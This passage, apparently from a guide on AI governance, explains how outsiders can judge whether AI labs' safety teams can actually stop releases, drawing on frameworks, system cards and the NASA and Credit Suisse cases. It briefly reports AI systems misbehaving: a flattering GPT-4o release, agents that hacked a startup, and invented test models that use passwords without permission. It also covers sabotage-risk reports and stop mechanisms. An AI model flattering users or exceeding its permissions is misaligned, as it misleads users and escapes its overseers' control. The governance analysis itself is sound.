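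A central team has advantages. Someone who sees all the results can notice that a model's moderate skills at hacking and at working unsupervised are dangerous together, while specialists in separate teams might each pass the model. A central team can also hold every product to the same standard, and its head doesn't need to stay on good terms with any one product manager. When something goes wrong, regulators and the company's staff know whose judgement to ask about. OpenAI has dissolved safety teams before, so employees may also read the loss of this one as a sign of what the company values.

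There is also a good case for placing safety staff with the engineers. TNW points out that a central function can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Safety staff who sit with the engineers hear about a new feature while it is still easy to change, and they know which tests are realistic. Colleagues are also more likely to mention a worrying result to them over lunch than to write to another department about it. This design would probably appeal to the ethics workers who spent their days trying to get product teams to answer.

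Events at OpenAI over the summer give some support to both sides. Before the Hugging Face breach, different people saw warning signs and nobody put them together, even though OpenAI still had a central team, which is supposed to do that. The team's job may not have included watching the company's own tests, so the missed signs don't prove that the old design had failed, but they make it harder to treat that design as the safe one. In August, after the change, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Something in the new arrangement could evidently still slow a model's development, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision to pause.

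NASA's engineers suggest a way to get most of both. They work beside the project, and someone outside it controls their careers and their funding. OpenAI's statement is compatible with this arrangement. It is also compatible with one in which Jain holds a meeting every week and the product teams decide everybody's pay. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know:

- who appraises the leader for cybersecurity and sets that person's pay
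- whether Jain or the product teams control the staff and computing time for testing
- who puts together the findings on different risks for the same model
- whom Jain reports to, and whether she can meet the board without that person

The last of these may matter most. TNW reports that OpenAI had moved its safety work back into its research organisation in July, when the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. If Jain's superior is also responsible for building the next model, the whole safety function depends on the people it assesses, whichever teams its members work in. The Safety Advisory Group, which neither the Financial Times report nor the denial was about, would offer only partial protection, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members.

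The turnover is a worry under either design. Within a few weeks, OpenAI replaced its head of safety and changed the role of its head of Preparedness, who had held the job for about five months. A new head of safety needs time to learn which test results to distrust and which executives will take a late-night call.

Based on public information, the reorganisation raises questions but is only weak evidence that OpenAI has downgraded safety. The planned share sale, which ETV Bharat says could happen in 2027, may answer some of them. A listed OpenAI would have to publish its top executives' pay and describe its board committees, so outsiders could check whether its head of safety ranks near the people who sell the models.

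### What a reporting line cannot show

People may have a good reporting line and not use it. Rodney Rocha did not send his email about Columbia because he did not want to bypass his superiors. A better reporting line would have given him someone else to send it to, but he might still not have sent it. Outsiders can ask when the head of safety last met the directors alone, and whether anything unwelcome came up. If the meetings are scheduled and the head of safety always reports that all is well, either the company is very safe or the head of safety is telling the directors what they like to hear.

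A direct line to the board may also make product engineers more careful about what they tell the safety staff, who would then have less to report. An organisation chart won't show this, but an outsider can look for it by asking the safety staff how they learned of the last serious problem. If they found out from a routine alert or from a customer, the engineers have probably stopped telling them things.

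Safety officials with direct access to the top can still be overruled. In June 2006 NASA reviewed whether the shuttle Discovery should fly the following month. The agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record against the launch, because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. Neither man worked for the shuttle programme, and their objection went straight to Griffin, the administrator. He overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, its crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle. The two men accepted that the crew had a refuge and did not take their objection further.

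Discovery flew on 4 July and returned safely, but that does not show that Griffin was right. The reporting lines had worked, since the written warning reached the person in charge in time and he answered it with reasons, but he was free to launch despite it.

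## Checking who can stop a release

NASA's chief engineer and head of safety could object to Discovery's launch but could not stop it. So outsiders need to know what a safety function can do when its superiors disagree with it, as well as whom it reports to.

A veto right is the authority to stop an action, not just to recommend stopping it. Companies often use words such as "review", "gate" or "sign-off" for arrangements that give far less authority. Outsiders can tell how much authority a safety function has by asking what happens if the decision owner wants to go ahead despite its objections.

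### Five degrees of authority

Suppose the head of safety at the invented network company opposes selling the full model. How much this matters depends on which of these powers the company has granted:

| Authority | What the head of safety can do | Who can reverse it | How it can become empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment | Send an opinion to the head of products | Nobody needs to, because the launch goes ahead anyway | The head of safety sees the model too late to say anything useful |
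| Recommend | Give advice that the head of products must consider before she decides | The head of products | She approves every launch and never answers the advice |
| Delay | Hold the launch for a fixed time, say two weeks | Nobody, but it lapses by itself | Everyone waits two weeks and nobody runs another test |
| Stop, subject to a recorded override | Block the launch until the chief executive overrules the block in writing | The chief executive | Overrides become routine and nobody reads the reasons |
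| Stop outright | Block the launch until the danger is gone | No executive, though the board may be able to | Managers call the launch an "update" that needs no approval |

The power to delay a release is more useful than it looks. Two weeks is enough time to rerun the 50 practice faults, and a head of products who has to wait anyway has little reason not to read the memo.

A stop with a recorded override is stronger than a recommendation, even though an executive has the last word in both cases. The head of products can put a model on sale by ignoring a recommendation, but a stop keeps it off the market until the chief executive has signed a reason for selling it. Many people who would leave a memo unanswered will hesitate to sign such a statement.

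Even an outright stop is rarely final, because whoever appoints the person who holds it can usually replace them.

The company must also be able to carry out the stop. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact halt an AI system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to halt it. On technical control, OpenAI reports that its Control Room system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. An outsider still needs to know who may give that instruction, and whether that person's bonus depends on the research.

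### How a stop loses its force

A company can keep a veto but define its trigger so that the veto almost never applies. Suppose the network company promises to stop any launch if the model exceeds its permissions in at least 10 of 50 test runs. A model that exceeds them in 12% of runs on average would reach 10 only about 7% of the time, so the head of safety could rarely use the veto to stop its launch.

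Vague triggers are harder to spot. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several companies also judge their risk relative to competitors. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and find that the change adds no meaningful overall risk. It must also admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

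A trigger can also cover the wrong event. A veto over public releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the models involved were still in testing. Stix and colleagues therefore propose a separate board to oversee internal deployment, along with a technical team to enforce the rules on who may use a model inside the company and for what.

A team can get around even a well-written veto by withholding information, because the veto holder can't stop a launch over test results they have never seen. An outsider should ask whether the holder can open the test records directly or only gets a summary from the team that wants to launch.

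Replacing the person who can stop a release is slower but leaves less evidence. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, and the company's leadership decides whether to reappoint them. A member who annoys the leadership may not get another term, and nobody has to dismiss them or explain why. Outsiders would struggle to notice because the 2025 framework does not name the members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out at the time.

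Turnover alone proves little, since people leave AI companies for many reasons. It becomes suspicious if the people who leave are the ones who objected.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules have changed in ways that are easy to miss. Under its first framework, from December 2023, the company could release only models that scored "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. The board could veto the leadership's decisions, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023).

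Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive decides, and the board may reverse that decision "where necessary". Leadership appoints the group's chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The group is asked to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

One provision lets any employee check on their leaders by asking for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, excluding highly sensitive information. A job candidate could ask a future colleague whether they have ever requested a summary and what they received.

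The board's power to reverse a decision is useful only if the directors hear about the decision in time. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it cannot undo what the model has already done.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power than the framework suggests. When OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it recorded commitments with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. These keep the committee within the non-profit foundation that controls the company. They also let the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. This gives the committee a real veto, which OpenAI would find harder to drop than a line in its own policy because it is part of an arrangement with the two attorneys general.

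Some evidence also suggests that the committee is independent of the commercial side. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He will attend the commercial company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was an early member of the committee but left in 2024. However, the committee gets most of its information from company staff, so an outsider should ask whether it sees every contested recommendation before launch or only those that leadership chooses to send.

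OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the law, adds a rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Before a launch, staff must write down why the risk is acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date. The document also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for the purposes of EU law. It refers readers to the 2025 framework for details of who decides on deployment, and the Irish directors have no role in that framework.

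The Astra model tested the strongest stop in OpenAI's framework. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also says that OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level. Free Press Journal reports that the update was still under way in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model at the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards it would need.

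This stop ends when OpenAI has written down adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The stop can still be a real constraint. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not continue their training runs until the runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Staff with a training run on hold therefore have a reason to finish the safeguards, but they have an equally good reason to argue that the safeguards are finished, so it matters a lot who checks.

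### Who decides at other companies

Anthropic gives one named official more authority. Stelling and colleagues scored the company 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, the highest score among the twelve companies, whose median was 0%.

That executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, so the officer could apparently hold up a launch by refusing to agree. Before going ahead, they share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. But in 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he was judging models he had helped build.

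The Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, which gives it influence over who runs the company but no direct power to stop a release. If the officer and the chief executive agreed on a launch that the Trust thought reckless, the Trust could object and later elect different directors. That threat may work well against repeated recklessness, but new directors would probably arrive too late to stop a single launch.

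Other companies had published less by 2025. Microsoft's framework gives the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates, after they receive the test results and a recommendation. Meta's also leaves the decision to senior leaders. Google DeepMind's sends plans for dealing with a dangerous model to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and lists some internal councils as examples. xAI's proposes a "risk owner" for each main danger, who would not necessarily have the power to stop a launch because of it.

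None of these four frameworks gives a safety official a clear veto over the executives. The companies may have stronger private rules, and they often revise the public ones, so an outsider should check the current text and ask who can refuse a launch the chief executive wants.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes what a stronger design might look like if the United States government took over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to block the training of new models or an expansion of what a model is allowed to do. Both the leadership and the technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Staff who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous by having a representative argue their case. Executives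 would find this board harder to remove than a committee they appoint themselves, although Congress could still change the law.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI used to have a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major new models before either company released them. On paper, this was one of the strongest powers a safety body has had in the AI industry, but people reportedly bypassed the board several times.

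In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did this without the safety board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop the wider release once it found out. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. It later corrected itself, saying some tests had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

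Two other disputes concern what Altman told his colleagues. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also writes that Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers thought a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's approval. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that idea.

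The evidence for the India tests is good, because Microsoft confirmed the main point against its own interest. The accounts of what Altman said are weaker. They come largely from people involved in the effort to remove him as chief executive in November 2023, and an honest misunderstanding could explain either account. A law firm later investigated his removal and, according to OpenAI's summary, concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety.

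In these disputes, people either did not ask the safety board about a launch or disagreed about whether they had to. Nobody overruled a refusal by the board, so giving it more voting power would not have helped. Its members needed to find out about a launch before it happened, and someone other than the people in a hurry needed to decide which launches required the board's review.

A company can deal with part of this by requiring the safety function's approval before every launch. If a launch goes ahead unless someone objects, a manager can avoid an objection by telling nobody. The network company could build the requirement into its software, so that a new model cannot reach customers until both the head of products and the head of safety have entered a code. To test whether an approval right is real, an outsider can ask an engineer what would actually happen if someone tried to release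 a model without approval.

### A four-part test

Descriptions of a stop are easy to write and hard to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any company claiming to have one should publish four things:

- **A named owner.** This is a person with defined authority, and a committee or job title won't do.
- **A date.** The company gives the day the arrangement took effect or will take effect.
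- **A number.** This is something an outsider could measure, such as how many decisions someone challenged, how many changed as a result, and how many the company stopped.
- **A stop that someone has used or tested.** Any test should take place under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stop can meet this requirement by admitting it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework would pass only part of this test. It is dated 15 April 2025 and makes the chief executive the default owner, but it also allows "a person designated by them", who could be anyone. It gives no count of how often leaders have gone against the advisory group. OpenAI has used stops since then, including an 11-day halt in autumn 2026 to training and evaluating its most capable models. An outsider would need the name of the person who ordered that halt before giving OpenAI full credit. The research groups in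 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* might provide the independent observers for future tests of a stop, if their agreements allow it.

The test does not measure how much power a safety function has. The network company could reply that its head of products has had the final say on every launch since 1 March, that she has overruled all nine objections since then, and that nobody has ever stopped a launch or tested stopping one. That answer has all four parts, but it also admits that the safety team has no influence. Such an admission would be very useful to an outsider, which is presumably why few companies would publish it.

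Nobody has yet tried the test on a group of companies to see whether those that pass make safer decisions. Its authors support their wider proposal with fifty older examples, from football referees to quarantine, and with several theories of how organisations work, but they write that none of these theories shows that their measures will succeed. They picked the examples themselves, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often such mechanisms fail. Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, which gives them relevant experience but also a commercial reason to like the idea. For now, the test is best used as a quick way to find out what a company has left vague.

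A count of stopped releases should not be treated as a score, because zero may mean that managers fix problems early or that the person who can stop a release is afraid to act. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, the bank that lost money on Archegos, and raised concerns for years. The regulator never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

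### The case against a veto

Some people who take safety seriously think a veto is a mistake, partly because they worry it encourages staff to hide problems from whoever holds it. If an engineer reports an odd result to a veto holder, the launch may be blocked, whereas reporting it to an adviser risks only an awkward meeting. To avoid losing the launch, the engineer might run the test on a network with no exposed passwords, or put it off until after the launch.

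This seems to me a serious drawback, and penalties for concealment only partly deal with it, because it's hard to prove that someone avoided looking. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests two better remedies. First, staff should have to report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level that triggers a pause, so that an ordinary report doesn't stop anyone's work. Second, at each major stage, the people who want to continue should have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. A team that hides its test results would have less evidence to present. It could still fabricate evidence, so the veto holder also needs to run a few tests independently.

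A veto may also make a company too cautious. People will blame the head of safety for an accident but will rarely notice a useful product that reached hospitals six months late. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a similar problem in medicine, where surgeons can keep their death rate low by refusing to operate on very sick patients.

The problem grows with the number of people who can stop a release. In a rocket launch, each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. Suppose a company copies this with five officials, each of whom would object to one in ten harmless releases. If they judge independently, 41% of harmless releases will draw at least one objection (1 − 0.9⁵). In practice the officials would often worry about the same releases, so the figure would be lower, but it could still be more than the company will tolerate. The company would then look for ways around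 the officials.

How much caution is too much depends on how disruptive a stop is. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord to halt the production line, and nobody may punish them for it. Toyota can give workers this power because most halts are short. An AI company could similarly let any tester pause an experiment for a day. Fewer people should be able to end a training run that has taken months, and someone else should review their decision quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose supervisors who could order a short emergency stop. Only an independent body could extend it, and the company would have a right to a fast appeal. Supervisors would also have to record their decisions not to act, so that one who never stops anything has to explain why.

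The remaining objection is that managers who know someone else can stop a launch may stop worrying about its risks. If the head of safety hasn't objected, the head of products can say that safety approved the launch. Something like this may have happened at the banks whose managers seem to have become less careful after their bank appointed a risk officer. Shifting responsibility in this way also fits badly with the three-lines model, which leaves responsibility for a risk with the people who take it.

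The usual reply is to require two decisions. The head of products signs a statement that the launch is worth its risks, and the head of safety separately decides whether to block it. If the model then opens a customer's payroll server, the company can ask both of them what they knew. This works only if the head of products has to give her own reasons, because writing "approved by safety" would let her pass the responsibility to the head of safety and still keep her bonus.

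These objections are good reasons to limit a veto, but I don't think they justify leaving a safety function with only the power to recommend. For most releases, a stop that the chief executive can override in writing seems the best compromise. The override protects the company from an overcautious head of safety, and having to put it in writing makes it embarrassing to ignore a careful one. An outright stop is worth its added drawbacks when the decision can't be undone, as when a company publishes a model's weights, which anyone can then copy and the company can't recall.

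## Reading what the organisation publishes

Most outsiders will never get to ask an engineer what would happen if someone tried to release a model without approval, but they can read the company's safety framework and system cards. Taken at face value, these documents are weak evidence, because the company writes them and a good writer can make a powerless safety team sound formidable. Outsiders learn about the safety team's influence mainly from passages that would have been painful or risky to publish if the company ignored its safety staff.

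### What to look for

Suppose the invented network company publishes a system card for its repair model. The most valuable line would be "The model used a password without permission in 6 of 50 test runs." Customers will ask about that number, so someone inside the company probably had to argue for publishing it. The company could describe the same model as having "performed well across a broad range of safety tests" at no risk to itself.

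On the page where it logs changes to its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the framework's first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second lapse matters more, because weak tests make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic responded to the delay by extending the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That is plausible, but when a company admits breaking a rule, an outsider should always note whether it then changes its conduct or the rule.

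Thresholds mean little unless the company set them before the test. If the network company has promised to stop at 5 runs in 50 and then finds 6, it has to stop or explain itself. Choosing a limit of 10 after seeing the 6 would only describe a decision it had already made. Stelling and colleagues report a similar case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking ability exceeded them, and the final framework, published the next month, no longer included them.

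A reader should also look for separate dates for the assessment and the decision, because publishing a card on launch day doesn't show whether the testers finished before anyone decided to launch. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report on the company's risks before the board receives it. When the policy calls for outside reviewers, they get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Their criticism may well improve the next decision, but it will often come too late for the current one. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

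Organisations rarely say publicly why they overrode an internal warning. OpenAI explained why it had launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, but only after withdrawing the model. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain publicly why the benefits of its models justify the risks, but not to publish any objections from internal reviewers.

A change log helps outsiders notice when an organisation changes a standard. Anthropic's log records that on 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic began applying ASL-3 to its models that month. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that the change made little difference to the risk. Without the log, few readers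 would have known to question the change.

Outside reviewers are most useful when the company cannot edit or suppress what they write. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic has since added such a promise to its policy. Its reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

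### Promises that someone could break

Anthropic writes in its policy, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Outsiders can tell from the publication dates whether the company keeps to this. Google DeepMind writes that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which allows it to update them every week or never.

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found several places where a firm promise had turned into a loose one:

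| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new analysis of threats | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| xAI | A commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" |

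A statement that a company "will" do something can still be too vague to check. Anthropic, for example, says it "will make a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard if doing so costs no more than it cost the rival, but outsiders can't tell how small an effort would break that promise. Readers can test each sentence by writing down what would count as a breach. If they can't, the sentence is best read as a description of what the company hopes to do.

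### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks far more systematically. They marked each of the twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, giving less credit for "may" than for "will", and two other researchers checked the marks for consistency. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. It would score 75% on risk governance, which covers who decides, who challenges them and who checks. The real companies had a median score of 20% on risk governance, and of 0% on having an executive risk officer.

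The imaginary company would still score only 39% for analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for this may not exist yet, whereas banks and airlines worked out most of the governance practices long ago. Weak governance is therefore harder to excuse, because a company doesn't need new research to name the person who can say no.

The scores cover only documents, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a company that breaks its promises can score well. xAI promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a system card. Companies outside the five leading developers got the best mark on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because it is easier to promise a lot when your models are not yet dangerous enough to test the promise. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with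 24%.

A company's ranking depends on what the assessors count. One assessment gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that considers companies' wider conduct, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta 5%.

Some of the marks are also out of date, although the criteria are less so. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 and had revised the new version three times by the end of May. OpenAI, which came second with 33%, said in August that it was rewriting its framework. Anthropic would probably score higher today on outside review and lower on its commitment to pause, for which it had scored 50%.

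### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and tried to answer them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024.

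OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13% and the average was 53%. The worst results were on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that a company left its models unguarded. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against spies in detail. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero largely don't develop models of their own, and Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

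The high scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising to, so its 83% is weak evidence that the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report after, say, six months on what they did. An outsider can also ask the company to name one thing it would have done differently without the commitment.

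### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level called for. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind, a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the pledge to pause.

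Anthropic's main argument for easing its safety restrictions was that one company cannot make the industry safe by stopping, because if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards it might need later could be impossible for one company to build.

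The new policy promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is probably what people worry about most.

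A company may drop a promise because it was never realistic, or because keeping it is becoming expensive. To tell which, an outsider can check how plainly the company said what it was giving up, what it offered instead, and what it did afterwards.

Anthropic was only fairly open about moving away from implied commitments to pause. It admitted at some length in its announcement that parts of its strategy had failed, but did not mention pausing. The policy's changelog lists the changes in earlier revisions one by one, but describes this one only as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. The clearest statement came from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that he wrote a separate blog post calling the move away from these commitments the biggest change of all.

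Williams and Freund also point out that the pledge had been weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The retreat began in October 2024, more than a year before the headlines, when a footnote in the second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

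In exchange, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised the regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but outsiders can check them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text of each old goal. In February, the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of getting past its own safeguards that worked at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for trying. Anthropic says it finished on 6 October, but it judged its own success.

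The February version requires outside review only when a report both covers a model capable of that doubling and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. In April Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the reviewers.

These additions don't replace the rule that Anthropic's safety staff could cite when they wanted to delay a launch. By the company's own account, the old policy worked as an "internal forcing function", because it made safeguards a requirement for launching a model. Staff who want a delay can now often cite only a goal.

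Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later warmed to it. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly, and that dropping it openly was the best option. They concede that a company convinces people the danger is real when it pauses, and that a report saying the risk is too high but the release will go ahead won't have the same effect.

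Anthropic's later conduct counts somewhat in its favour. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. He described the delays as costly. So the company was willing to pause without a pledge. But the Hugging Face breach had put the whole industry under pressure, and Anthropic had continued to release models in the preceding months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and considers even its best standards "woefully inadequate".

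In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. In February Anthropic gave up a requirement, though one with loopholes, and asked people to rely on its willingness instead. That is a retreat, though Anthropic explained it better than most companies explain theirs.

### Reading the Claude Opus 4.6 system card

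Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month, while the old policy was still in force. One of that policy's thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

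The threshold passes the test of timing, since Anthropic had set it in March 2025. Anthropic also wrote in the card that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left this out, because it gives critics a reason to doubt the conclusion.

The doubt about the test result also led to extra work, which is better evidence of influence than anything in the card's wording. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, but this was an "external-facing version". To find out whether the report could have affected the release, an outsider would need to know when staff finished the internal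 version and who had read it before the launch.

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic abolished the threshold. Its new policy has a single threshold for AI research, corresponding to the higher of the old policy's two, and no longer requires an affirmative case. A reader who compares the card with the change log can see that the company raised the threshold just as its assessors were losing confidence that its models were below it. The card alone would suggest that the company takes its assessors' doubts seriously.

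The reason for the change may be innocent. Anthropic says it found fixed thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, and a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell where it lies. The new policy also treats sabotage as a separate risk to be covered in the Risk Reports, so some of the analysis should continue. But the timing is bad enough that an outsider should ask whether the people who assessed Opus 4.6 supported the change. The same check is worth making with every new card. In May, for instance, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, so a reader of a later card needs to know which version the testers used.

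### Does disclosure punish honest companies?

One objection is that close reading rewards companies that write well and punishes those that are frank. Suppose the network company publishes its 6 runs in 50, while a competitor with an equally risky model publishes two well-written pages about its commitment to safety. Journalists quote the figure, and some customers switch to the competitor. The network company then has a reason to publish the same kind of statement the next year.

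Companies that make specific safety commitments are easier to fault than companies that make vague ones. Anthropic's tests counted as three days late only because it had set itself a deadline, and seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored 10% or less on committing to regular testing. Laws that fine a developer for violating its own framework may give developers another reason to be vague. According to Williams and Freund, one argument for Anthropic's revision of its policy was that the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

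Readers can reduce the problem by changing what they reward. Reporting the 6 in 50 takes no writing skill, and it should count in favour of the network company's safety function even if it counts against the model. Readers of the competitor's two pages should ask for its number. If it has none, it may not have run the test, and not testing is worse than getting a bad result.

It also helps to consult readers who won't be swayed by polished writing. Anthropic promises to share its complete Risk Reports with all staff who have ordinary security clearance. A job candidate could ask one of them whether the public version gives the same impression as the full one. The employee may not be free to give details, but even a yes or no would be useful.

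## Checking whether assessments change decisions

An organisation can set up a good reporting line, grant a veto and publish a frank system card without giving up anything it wanted to do, but it usually loses something when it changes a decision. If the invented network company delays its launch because of the testers' memo, it loses three weeks of sales, which is a large loss to accept just for appearances.

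What a company does is better evidence that its safety assessments have influence than how its safety function is organised, as long as an outsider can connect the company's actions to an assessment. Companies delay products for many reasons, including late code and a shortage of chips. If the engineers were already a month behind, a three-week delay after an assessment doesn't show that the assessment had any effect. To credit the safety function with a delay, an outsider needs to know what the company planned before the assessment, what the assessors said, and what the company did next.

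### What to count

Five measures are useful, and all of them can mislead:

| Measure | Example from the network company | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
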